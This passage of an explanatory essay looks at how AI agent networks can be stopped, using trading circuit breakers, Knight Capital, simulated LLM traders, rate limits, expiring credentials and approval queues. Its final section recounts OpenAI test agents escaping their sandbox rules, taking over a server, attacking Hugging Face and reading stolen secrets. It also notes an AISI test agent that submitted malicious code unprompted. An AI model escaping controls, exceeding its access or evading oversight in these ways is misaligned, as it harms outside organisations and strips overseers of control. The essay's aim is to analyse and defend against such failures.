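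In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel. His were large orders to sell. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year.

The regulators' investigation took almost five months, and the charges against Sarao came after five years. Stop Logic could work without identifying the cause because it measured only where the price was about to go. That gives it an advantage over a person who wants to understand a problem before stopping it.

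### The rules that followed

Regulators first introduced a five-minute trading pause for any large company's stock that moved 10% within five minutes. Starting in 2013, they replaced it with a system called limit up-limit down, and they rewrote the market-wide circuit breaker.

| Rule | Quantity measured | Limit | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit up-limit down, large companies | Share price against its average over the previous five minutes | 5% up or down | No trades beyond the limit; a five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
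| Limit up-limit down, most other companies | The same | 10% up or down | The same |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 against the previous day's close | 7% fall | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | The same | 13% fall | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | The same | 20% fall | Trading ends for the day |

The limits for single shares are wider when a share costs $3 or less, and some widen near the close. They apply on every exchange, so a paused share can no longer trade on another one. They also forbid any trade outside the band, even before a pause starts, which rules out sales at a penny. The market-wide rule is more sensitive than the old one. On 6 May 2010 the S&P 500 fell more than 8% below its previous close, which would trigger a level 1 halt today.

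Price limits protect a market but don't show which firm is at fault. The SEC therefore made rules requiring brokers to run their own checks as well. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC enforcement order against a broker that broke these rules, sets them out. A broker must have controls designed to block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify the system every year.

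European rules go further and require a kill function. Since 2018, firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, on every venue. Venues must also be able to cancel a member's orders, which helps when the member's own systems have failed.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. It used a program called a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares already bought to determine when to stop, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never tested the function again. The new code reused the signal that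 had switched the old function on.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. According to the SEC, 212 customer orders turned into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, so 1,000 actions a second is realistic for trading software. Knight had mistakenly bought $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $170,000 for each second of the fault.

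Knight had the information it needed to stop sooner. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alarms and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw large holdings build up in an account with a $2 million limit. The unwanted positions together grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop tied to that limit would probably have acted almost at once. But Knight had not tied the limit to anything, and its monitoring screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

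The first repair attempt made matters worse. Engineers searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old function active on all eight. In terms of *N* = *rT*, they were trying to shorten *T* but raised *r*. Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure specifying when staff should do so.

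Knight's existing controls measured the wrong thing. One of them capped how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the problem was the number of orders, and the cap did not cover these orders anyway. The SEC suggested a simpler test, comparing the number of orders leaving the router with the number entering it. This would have made the problem obvious, because the router sent out millions of orders in response to 212. Knight already had automatic stops in one of its trading groups, where strategies shut down when they reached a loss limit, but it had not built one for the router.

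A person could have shut the system down within Knight's 45 minutes, though the case is often used as an example of machines outrunning people. It shows more clearly that a firm cannot rely on working out its response during the emergency. It also shows the limits of regulation, since the SEC's rule on brokers' controls had applied to Knight for over a year and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that March.

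### Automatic halts tested on simulated trading agents

Nobody has yet seen AI agents cause a crash in a real market, but Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated one in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. They asked three language models what they would do with 300 shares under various conditions. When the models saw an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation, two sold every time and the third sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of simple agents that traded like these models into an artificial market for a single stock.

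They tested three shocks: the fake headline, a moderate sale by somebody else, and a large sale modelled on 2010. They also tried several controls. An automatic freeze blocked new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, without any input from the model. A hard limit stopped any agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. A source check kept agents from acting on a headline unless a second source confirmed it. The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents that traded like a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

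| Setting | Fake headline | Moderate sale | Large sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| With automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| With hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| With source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The freeze worked against all three shocks, while the source check helped only when a headline caused the trouble. Like Stop Logic, the freeze required no information about the cause.

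These agents were slow, each deciding once every four minutes, the delay that Wang and Saxena measured in a published trading agent. Four hundred of them could send fewer than two orders a second, compared with Knight's 1,500 trades a second, yet they crashed the market every time the headline appeared. The harm came from many agents selling everything within the same few minutes, which a breaker that counted actions per second would barely have detected.

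Limit up-limit down did badly for a related reason, and its failure shows that even a well-tested rule can miss trouble its designers did not have in mind. Wang and Saxena modelled the version for large companies, and its pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. They put the average fall at nearly 10%, but the 5% limit is measured from the average price of the last five minutes, so a fall spread over several minutes drags the limit down with it. That may be why the price never stayed at the limit for 15 seconds.

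The effect of an automatic rule also depends on what it does once triggered. Wang and Saxena's hard limit, which stopped agents from trading, calmed the market. When they replaced it with a stop-loss, which used the same 3% threshold but sold an agent's shares once the price had dropped far enough, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price losing more than half its value. Each agent's sale pushed the price down to the point where the next agent sold.

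The simulation probably overstates how well the freeze works. It includes traders who always buy when the price is below $100, so a pause is bound to help because buyers will be there afterwards, whereas in 2010 the buyers of individual shares withdrew. The freeze also stopped trading in calm conditions, on average 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents, although a looser threshold reduced this to 0.2.

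Wang and Saxena looked at 15 published designs for trading agents, and none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Asking the model to stop could take four minutes. Code was available for seven of the designs, and none of it enforced a loss limit or a cap on holdings outside the model. These are research designs that do not place real orders, but anyone who connected one to a brokerage account would be trading without these controls unless they added them.

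### Which conditions an agent network can meet

CME's pause benefited from a single operator, a quantity worth measuring, a rule set in advance, and orders the exchange could hold. Agent networks vary widely in how many of these they have.

CME ran the exchange where the E-Mini traded, so its software could stop every buyer and seller at once. An operator that can cut all its agents off from their model is in a similar position. Agents with several owners are more like the share market of 2010, because no single halt reaches them all. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that groups of agents are beginning to work across organisations, and ask what the chain of command is when they conflict. Regulators solved the lack of a common halt for shares by making every exchange follow the same limits. No equivalent regulator can impose a common halt on companies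 that run agents.

Finding something to measure is probably harder. A market's price sums up the actions of thousands of traders in one number, and a sudden fall usually means trouble. An agent network has no such number. An operator could count actions, spending, new agents or refused requests, or compare the work coming out with the tasks going in, as the SEC suggested for Knight's router. Each of these measures would catch some runaway processes, but none would catch an agent that sends one confidential file to the wrong person, because a single email barely changes any total. A breaker is good at stopping excessive activity, but much of what people fear from agents is a small number of bad actions.

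An exchange can test a new rule on recordings of past trading. Operators can similarly test rules on logs of their agents' work, and they can rehearse a halt. But agents' actions are more varied than orders to buy and sell, and a new model may behave differently from the one in the logs. The stop-loss in Wang and Saxena's simulation shows the risk of skipping such tests.

The last condition is that a halt can hold actions already under way. An order to buy does nothing until the exchange matches it with a seller, so CME could hold thousands of orders for five seconds without harming anyone. An operator can do the same by sending an agent's emails and payments through a queue it controls. Without a queue, each action takes effect as soon as the agent calls the outside service, and a halt can stop only later ones.

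### Nvidia's Sentry

Companies have begun to sell automatic halts for agents. On 28 September 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced the Open Agent Safety Platform. NVIDIA (2026) cites recent cases of agents breaking out of their test environments as the reason for the platform, and argues that agents need controls independent of the agents themselves. The platform consists of OpenShell, software that confines each agent and checks its requests against the operator's rules, and Sentry, an optional hardware component.

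Sentry runs on a separate processor, so an agent cannot switch it off by tampering with the computer the agent runs on. In one of Nvidia's system designs, that processor sits between the agent and its AI model, as Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains. If the agent tries to cross the boundary that OpenShell has set, Sentry can cut it off. Like an exchange, this is a good place for a breaker, because the agent cannot choose its next action without passing through it. A breaker there does less about what the agent has already started, such as a program on another company's server, which needs no further decisions from the model.

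According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, Nvidia claims that Sentry can quarantine or stop an agent in milliseconds. At 1,000 actions a second, a delay of 1 to 100 milliseconds would let through between 1 and 100 actions. This would be much faster than the three minutes that Pan's kill switch could take. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells hardware, and the launch coverage in Help Net Security, Infosecurity Magazine and Gulf News mentions no independent test of it.

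Even if Nvidia's figure is right, it covers only part of the stop delay, because Nvidia counts from the moment an agent tries to do something forbidden. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* notes that Sentry enforces boundaries set beforehand, and calls it a safety net rather than a universal off switch. Knight's router had permission to send orders to exchanges, and it did nothing else for 45 minutes. Restricting where it could send orders would not have stopped it, but a limit on how many it could send would have, if Knight had set one.

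## The view that damage must be limited in advance

Because a circuit breaker can miss a problem and an order to stop can arrive late or get lost, some engineers and lawyers want to limit in advance the harm agents can do while nobody is stopping them. Perez proposes one layer of reform to make sure that somebody can stop a dangerous system, and a second to provide safeguards for when the stop fails. He considers the second layer necessary because he regards failure as normal in complex, tightly connected systems. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, made a similar case in a November 2026 essay. According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*, he wrote that drivers keep the emergency brake as a last resort and rely on the rest of the car to keep them safe, and that AI systems should work the same way.

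A limit set in advance applies all the time, so it doesn't depend on anyone detecting a problem. But this means it also restricts useful work when nothing is going wrong.

### Limits on speed

An operator can decide how many irreversible actions it could accept before a stop takes effect. If that number is *B*, turning round the formula for irreversible overshoot gives the fastest rate at which the network can safely act:

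*r* ≤ *B* / (*qT*)

In the earlier example, a network carries out 1,000 actions a second, 1% of them are irreversible, and a stop takes 60 seconds. If the operator can accept 10 irreversible actions during those 60 seconds, the network can carry out at most 10 / (0.01 × 60), or about 17, actions a second. It would have to run 60 times slower.

Few companies would give up that much speed, but they may not have to. The operator can restrict irreversible actions to 10 a minute and let the agents search, read and draft without a limit. This is also safer, because *q* is estimated from normal work and may change when something goes wrong. Knight's faulty router, for example, did nothing except send orders. If every action of a faulty network were irreversible, a limit of 17 actions a second would let through about 1,000 of them in a minute, while the limit on irreversible actions would still allow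 only 10.

The limit still severely slows the irreversible actions themselves, from 600 a minute to 10. A company that needs to send 600 emails a minute would have to accept a larger *B* or find a way to stop the network within a second.

If an agent is limited to 10 actions a minute and the counter resets at the start of each minute, a fault that begins just before the reset can let 20 actions through within a few seconds. Counting over the previous 60 seconds prevents this. The limit also has to cover the whole network of agents, because an agent could otherwise multiply its allowance by starting other agents.

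A harder problem is that the formula requires a value for *T*, and people who hold this view believe that a stop may never come. A limit of 10 irreversible actions a minute slows the damage but doesn't cap it. If nobody acts for 21 minutes, the limit allows 210 such actions. An operator who wants a cap can instead give the network a total allowance, say 10 irreversible actions, and have a person review the work before granting 10 more. The overshoot then no longer depends on how long the stop takes, as with the missile launcher that runs out of ammunition.

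Trains can't stop instantly, so railways have long had to plan for a delay. Perez, who uses railways as one of his models for stopping AI, notes that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which work along the whole train and let the engineer control its speed. The law can't eliminate braking distance, but it can set how fast trains run and how far apart they stay. Slowing down also helps an agent network, though less than it helps a train. With constant braking, halving a train's speed cuts its stopping distance to a quarter, while halving the rate at which agents work only halves the damage they do before an order to stop reaches them.

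### Permissions that run out

An expiring permission lapses after a fixed time unless somebody renews it. The operator can stop an agent that depends on one by not renewing it, even if no message can reach the agent.

Computer scientists call this a lease. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed it in *Leases* (1989) for computers that share files over a network. These computers often keep their own copies of files from a central server to avoid fetching them again, but a copy becomes out of date if somebody changes the original. Gray and Cheriton's server therefore gave each computer a lease on its copy for a limited term. During that term, the server would not let anyone change the file without first getting approval from the computer that held the lease. If that computer had crashed or lost its connection, the server waited for the term to end and then allowed the change. This was safe because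 the lease had also expired on the missing computer, which would no longer rely on its copy.

The method can fail if the holder's clock runs slow, because the holder may keep using a lease that has expired by the server's clock. A fast clock doesn't cause this problem, because it only makes the holder give up its lease early.

An operator can apply the same idea to agents by issuing them credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, that other services accept only until a certain time. Suppose the operator loses contact with its agents when their permissions have *R* seconds left, and the clocks disagree by at most *e* seconds. The agents can then start at most

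*r*(*R* + *e*)

further actions. The worst case comes just after a renewal, when *R* equals the full term. This bound assumes that the services check the time themselves, since a faulty agent might ignore its own deadline. It also leaves out actions that a service has already accepted and finishes later.

Shorter terms reduce the overshoot but require more renewals. The table again uses the network of 1,000 agents that each act once a second. It ignores clock error and assumes each agent renews only when its permission is about to end.

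| Length of permission | Renewals a second | Most irreversible actions after contact is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 seconds | 167 | 60 |
| 1 minute | 17 | 600 |
| 10 minutes | 1.7 | 6,000 |
| 1 hour | 0.3 | 36,000 |

Making the term ten times shorter cuts the overshoot to a tenth but multiplies the renewals by ten. Even the shortest term in the table needs far fewer messages than asking for permission before each of the 1,000 actions. Gray and Cheriton found a similar reduction in the system they studied, where a ten-second lease removed about 90% of the traffic that the computers would have needed to check their copies at every use.

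American bombers followed a similar rule during the Cold War. Strategic Air Command could launch them on an uncertain warning because the crews had orders to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded message to continue. Their permission ran out at a place instead of a time, and a bomber with a broken radio would come home. A missile needed no further permission after launch, and nobody could call it back. The weakness of the bombers' rule was that an enemy who jammed the radio might have turned back an attack the president had ordered.

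Website security provides a more recent precedent. A site proves its identity with a certificate from a company that browsers trust. If somebody steals the site's secret key, that company can revoke the certificate, but the browser has to find out. For years, many browsers checked with a server whether a certificate was still valid and accepted it if they got no answer, because they would otherwise have blocked working sites whenever the server failed. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared these checks in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, since an attacker who controlled the connection could block them.

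Browser makers and certificate companies shortened the maximum life of certificates, partly because revocation was so unreliable. The limit fell to 398 days in 2020 and 200 days in March 2026, and it will fall to 47 days in 2029. A stolen key will then be useful for weeks instead of a year or more, even if no browser receives notice of the theft. Agents would need a much shorter limit, since the network in the example could carry out about 40 million irreversible actions in 47 days.

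Expiry can also halt work that nobody wanted to stop. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for most of a day on O2's British network, which served about 32 million people. Supporters of short terms reply that people forget renewals due every few years, whereas renewals due every few minutes have to be automatic. Agents can also ask for a new permission when half the term remains, which doubles the number of requests but lets them keep working through a failure of the renewal service that lasts up to half a term. With one-minute permissions, that allows 30 seconds to repair the service or switch to a spare. A longer term allows more time for repairs but also lets a runaway agent continue for longer.

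However, a program that renews every permission unless somebody objects will keep a faulty network running until somebody notices the fault and objects. Such a program would have kept renewing the permission of Knight's router throughout the 45 minutes. Expiring permissions therefore limit how long an order takes to arrive and take effect, but they do little to reduce the time people need to notice a fault and decide what to do.

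An operator can shorten that time by stopping agents when staff don't respond. Gulf News describes such a rule at OpenAI. After one of the company's most severe monitoring alerts, the flagged activity should pause unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The rule covers cases where nobody answers the page, but something still has to raise the alert. If the agents in the example kept working for those 30 minutes, they could carry out 18,000 irreversible actions.

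### Waiting and approval

An operator can also hold back each irreversible action for a while before it takes effect. Some email programs already do this when they keep a message for a few seconds in case the sender thinks better of it. If the wait is *D* seconds and a stop cancels everything still waiting, the irreversible overshoot falls to

*qr*(*T* − *D*)

and to zero if the stop arrives within the wait. In the example, a ten-minute wait gives complete protection when the stop takes 60 seconds. If the stop takes 21 minutes, the wait reduces the irreversible overshoot from 12,600 actions to 6,600.

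A waiting period delays each action but doesn't reduce how many the agents complete in a day, because once the first ten minutes have passed, actions leave the queue as fast as they enter it. The network in the example would have about 6,000 actions waiting at any moment. The delay is most harmful when each step depends on the one before. A task with 20 irreversible steps in a row would take more than three hours longer. Some actions are also useless if they come late, such as a bid in an auction that is about to close.

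Requiring human approval gives stronger protection than requiring a wait. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that an AI agent in its cyber tests submitted malicious code without being told to, and a human maintainer refused it. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, so the case doesn't show how the versions on public sale behave.

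The number of approvals is a serious obstacle. If the network tries to take ten irreversible actions every second and a person needs 30 seconds to consider each one, reviewing them all would keep 300 people busy. A single reviewer could approve only two a minute. Requiring human approval therefore also limits how fast the network can act, often severely.

Reviewers who face too many requests may stop reading them. Amazon's Eric Brandwine compares these reviewers to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less careful after weeks of false ones (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). People take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. He concludes that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard".

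Leaving people out has caused problems at Amazon too. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused several outages after engineers let it make changes with minimal oversight. Brandwine's point is a better argument for asking people less often than for never asking them. A reviewer who sees five requests a day can examine each one, and an operator can test whether the reviewer is still paying attention. Airports test their baggage screeners this way by occasionally showing them an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag.

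### Actions that look harmless

Waits and approvals protect only against actions that somebody has marked as irreversible, and some irreversible actions are easy to miss. An agent can leak confidential data just by opening a web page, because the address it requests can carry the data to whoever runs the page. Two reversible actions can also have an irreversible result together. A deleted file can be restored from its backup, and a deleted backup can be remade from the file, but neither can be recovered once an agent has deleted both.

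People who write security guidance accept that this is difficult. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has drawn up a framework for judging which defensive actions are safe enough to leave to AI. The safest often involve advising a person instead of changing a system directly. But Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says researchers still need ways to prove that "low risk" actions are low risk, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. One idea is to have AI examine a program and show every network connection it could make.

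Until such proofs exist, an operator can treat every action as irreversible unless it has a good reason to think otherwise. This is safer, but it sends more requests to reviewers, who then give less attention to each. An operator cannot fully answer both objections, because answering one makes the other harder to answer. A total allowance helps somewhat because it can cover every action, including those that nobody thought dangerous, but it cannot help when a single action does all the harm.

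### Rivals without limits

A company that slows its agents may lose business to one that doesn't. Governments face the same pressure in war. During the Cold War, the United States made its bombers easy to recall, yet both superpowers also built more than a thousand land-based missiles that nobody could recall, because missiles were faster and harder for an enemy to stop.

Companies have some protections that rival armies lack. The services that agents use can impose their own limits, whatever the agents' operator prefers. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to defend against criminals who attack with teams of agents by limiting how many requests each account, access token or session can make, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. An attacker could get round that by opening more accounts, so the NCSC also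 recommended slowing the creation of new ones.

The law may also push rival companies to limit their agents. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures that limit its authority and let the company withdraw it. Courts compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it could prevent, and an agent that acts at scale without human review could do a great deal of harm. A limit therefore costs a company less than it seems, because a company without one is more likely to be sued. A suit that California filed on 16 November 2026 may test part of this argument. It accuses OpenAI of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

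Neither protection works between hostile states, because they don't share a court. Even among companies, a limit is costly when the work depends on fast, irreversible actions, as trading does.

### How far current guidance goes

Recent official advice contains several parts of this view. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). An organisation can avoid overshoot by not deploying an agent, and the agencies suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive tasks before turning to agents, including dropping tasks of little value.

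The NCSC followed with its own interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised. Turner gives a detailed account in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC wants credentials to have the shortest workable lifetime, which is the idea behind a lease. It recommends blocking network connections by default and allowing only those an agent needs. Where that is impractical, an organisation can require a person to approve any communication outside agreed limits.

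It also warns organisations not to rely on written instructions alone. An agent on a long task may compress its record of earlier text to save space, and can lose an important constraint in those instructions as a result. A limit enforced by the network cannot be lost in this way.

Another suggestion is to run early experiments during office hours, and to let agents work at night or at weekends only after the controls have proved effective. The formula for the rate limit supports this, because a stop takes longer when nobody is watching, so a rate that is acceptable during office hours may be too fast at night.

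The NCSC still says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" at once, which may mean cutting an agent's network access and its link to the AI model as well as ending its program. As Turner and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describe it, the NCSC's advice mainly restricts what an agent can reach and for how long. Neither mentions limits on how many actions an organisation's own agents may take, or a waiting period before irreversible ones.

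The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers both limiting agents in advance and stopping them once they are running. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote it with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, after a conference in Singapore that May. Its companion report lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents, starting at the design stage with least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Interruptibility is eighth, among the principles for agents already in operation. The contributors say that some of the ten are well established and supported by tools, while others, especially those concerning groups of agents, are still being researched. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so better incentives to use those methods matter as much as developing new methods.

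Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping.

Garman's essay is the clearest statement of the view from industry, but he has a commercial interest in the subject. AWS rents out the computers and software on which companies run agents, and he published the essay days before its annual conference, as TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026) points out. He compares AI models to water, which has no intent but gets into a basement through any crack in the foundation. He wants developers to test their controls under stress and monitor their models continuously, and he accepts that safety might require a company to halt new models while others keep releasing theirs.

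His most specific rule is that an agent should have no more permissions than the person operating it, and often fewer. The rule would prevent an agent from opening files that its operator is not allowed to see, but it would not limit the agent's speed. Companies give employees permissions assuming that people will use them at human speed. An employee who is allowed to delete any customer's record might delete a few in a day, but an agent with the same permission, deleting one a second, could delete 3,600 in an hour.

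## The view that noticing and deciding cause most of the delay

In the best-documented agent incident of 2026, the order to stop came late mainly because people had not noticed the trouble or had not decided to end it. The three earlier views all start from machines that act faster than people can respond, but these agents appear to have acted far more slowly than trading programs do. If this incident is typical, better alarms and clearer rules about who can stop the agents would prevent a lot of harm, while a faster kill switch would prevent little.

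Perez comes closest to defending this view. He argues that stopping is something institutions do and that the switch is only one part of it, although he thinks agents that can resist a switch are a harder case. In terms of *N* = *rT*, the view is that *r* is low and that people account for most of *T*.

### How fast agents act

An agent has to wait for its AI model before it can choose its next action. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described the usual loop in 2024. A program sends the model a transcript of the work so far, reads the next action out of the reply, carries it out, adds the result to the transcript and sends everything back. If the model takes *m* seconds to produce each step and the action itself takes *w* seconds, one agent's rate is

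*r* = 1 / (*m* + *w*)

If the model takes five seconds to reply and each action takes five seconds to run, the agent acts six times a minute. To act 1,000 times a second, it would need a model that replied in under a millisecond. Some agents can request several actions in one reply, but that only multiplies the rate by the number of actions requested.

Few people have published measurements of how fast agents act. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described leaving a coding agent to work on the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments in two days, according to Fortune (2026). Each experiment takes several steps, so the agent took more than 700 actions.

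The July attack on Hugging Face provides better data. The company's engineers recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, made between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (times are UTC unless marked otherwise). The count appears in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which is quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. noze's summary of the same document, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, breaks the total down by day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another in about five days.

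| Activity | Count | Average pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight Capital's router, 2012 | More than 4 million trades in 45 minutes | About 1,500 a second |
| The unnamed agent in Pan's essay | 9,200 tickets and calls in 43 minutes | 3.6 a second |
| Messages and files among about 1,200 OpenAI agents | More than 70,000 in about five days | One every 6 seconds |
| Recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack, busiest day | 7,677 in a day | One every 11 seconds |
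| Recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack, whole period | About 17,600 in four and a half days | One every 22 seconds |
| Karpathy's agent | 700 experiments in two days | One every 4 minutes |

Hugging Face describes the attack as running at machine speed. No person could have kept it up for four and a half days without sleep, but a person can type commands at the attack's pace of one every 22 seconds. Most of the recorded actions failed, according to a July 2026 article in Fortune, so successful ones came less often.

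In November 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that hackers it called GTG-1002 had used its coding agent in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. A few agents running in parallel could reach that rate. Anthropic responded much more slowly, spending ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it identified them.

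A big operator's agents can still take 1,000 actions a second, the rate in the earlier examples. METR's researchers report that the tests OpenAI began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. Running at once, 10,000 agents would reach that rate if each acted every ten seconds.

But the overshoot includes only the actions that somebody wants to stop, and only about 700 of those agents, a minority, took part in the attack. If each took one action every ten seconds, together they would complete 70 a second, about 1,500 times the average that Hugging Face recorded. The true rate could lie anywhere between the two, because Hugging Face's engineers worked from logs on a code sandbox and would have missed actions elsewhere, and because not all 700 agents were active throughout. OpenAI also removed some numerical detail about the agents' transcripts from METR's report, which makes the combined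 rate harder to estimate.

Agents can also start ordinary programs, which don't have to wait for a model. During the attack, a small program that agents had placed on Hugging Face's machines checked for new commands every five seconds, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents ran code on 41 of those machines. If the program had been on all 41, its copies would together have made about eight checks a second, without a model choosing any of them. An agent could start a much faster program, such as one that deletes files in a loop.

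The claim that *r* is low is therefore well supported for single agents, less certain for large groups of agents, and wrong for the programs that agents can start.

### The July 2026 incident

The claim about *T* doesn't depend on the rate. At Hugging Face's recorded average, the three minutes that Pan's kill switch could take would allow about eight actions, and a day in which nobody noticed would allow about 3,900. If the true rate was a thousand times higher, both numbers would be too, and the day would still allow 480 times as many actions as the three minutes.

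OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones are open. The staff who responded traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills and found that the agents were using an internal server to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

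Noticing was quick that time, since the agents had taken control of the server only the evening before. OpenAI lost time on the decision, which may have looked reasonable because signs of hacking proved little when OpenAI had told the agents to hack.

The agents kept using the server for another week, until their traffic crashed it late on 4 July. The next day, staff investigating the outage found that somebody had gained administrator control, and they took the server offline. The June responders had found the message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know it existed or grasp its importance. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

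Stopping the test on 27 June might therefore not have prevented the attack. A stop order doesn't fix whatever allowed the activity to go wrong. The shutdown on 5 July did stop the activity, but agents in new tests were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, when the agents were preparing on other companies' services. OpenAI dates it to the agents' first success against Hugging Face's own systems, at 04:38 on 11 July, when one of them obtained confidential data. The last recorded action came about 58 hours later, on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access.

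Noticing the attack seems to have taken most of those 58 hours. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools produced signals, but nobody raised their priority or connected them during the attack. Hugging Face said in its first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". 11 July was a Saturday, and the company cut the agents off on the Monday.

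OpenAI's alerts also came at weekends, on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. OpenAI doesn't blame the timing, but the pattern supports the NCSC's advice to run early experiments during office hours.

Even after Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI did not suspect its own agents. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The software developer Simon Willison, working from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates this contact to 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). On 19 July a monitoring tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's systems, and staff traced it to the same kind of test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of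 them during its response, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI's times allow a rough division of its delay, counted from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July.

| Part of the delay | Ends when | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Monitoring tool raises an alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
| Deciding | Staff begin stopping the tests, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
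| Sending and taking effect | OpenAI has blocked new launches of the test, by 20 July | At most about 30 hours |

Noticing took up at least 88% of the total delay. The stop came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so it did not help the company. A perfect kill switch at OpenAI would have made no difference, because nobody there knew of a reason to use it.

The agents still did harm during the five and a half hours people spent deciding. On 19 July, agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other systems. An hour and a quarter later, they had full control of one of the underlying machines. Investigating before acting is sensible when a stop is disruptive, but here the agents gained more access while people were working out what the alert meant.

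Sending the order also took time. OpenAI widened the stop from one test to the whole family of models behind most of the attack, and by 23 July staff reported that everything using those models had shut down. On 29 July they found one more version still running and shut it down. Much of that time went into deciding how much to shut down, but the last version was still running because the order had not been delivered everywhere.

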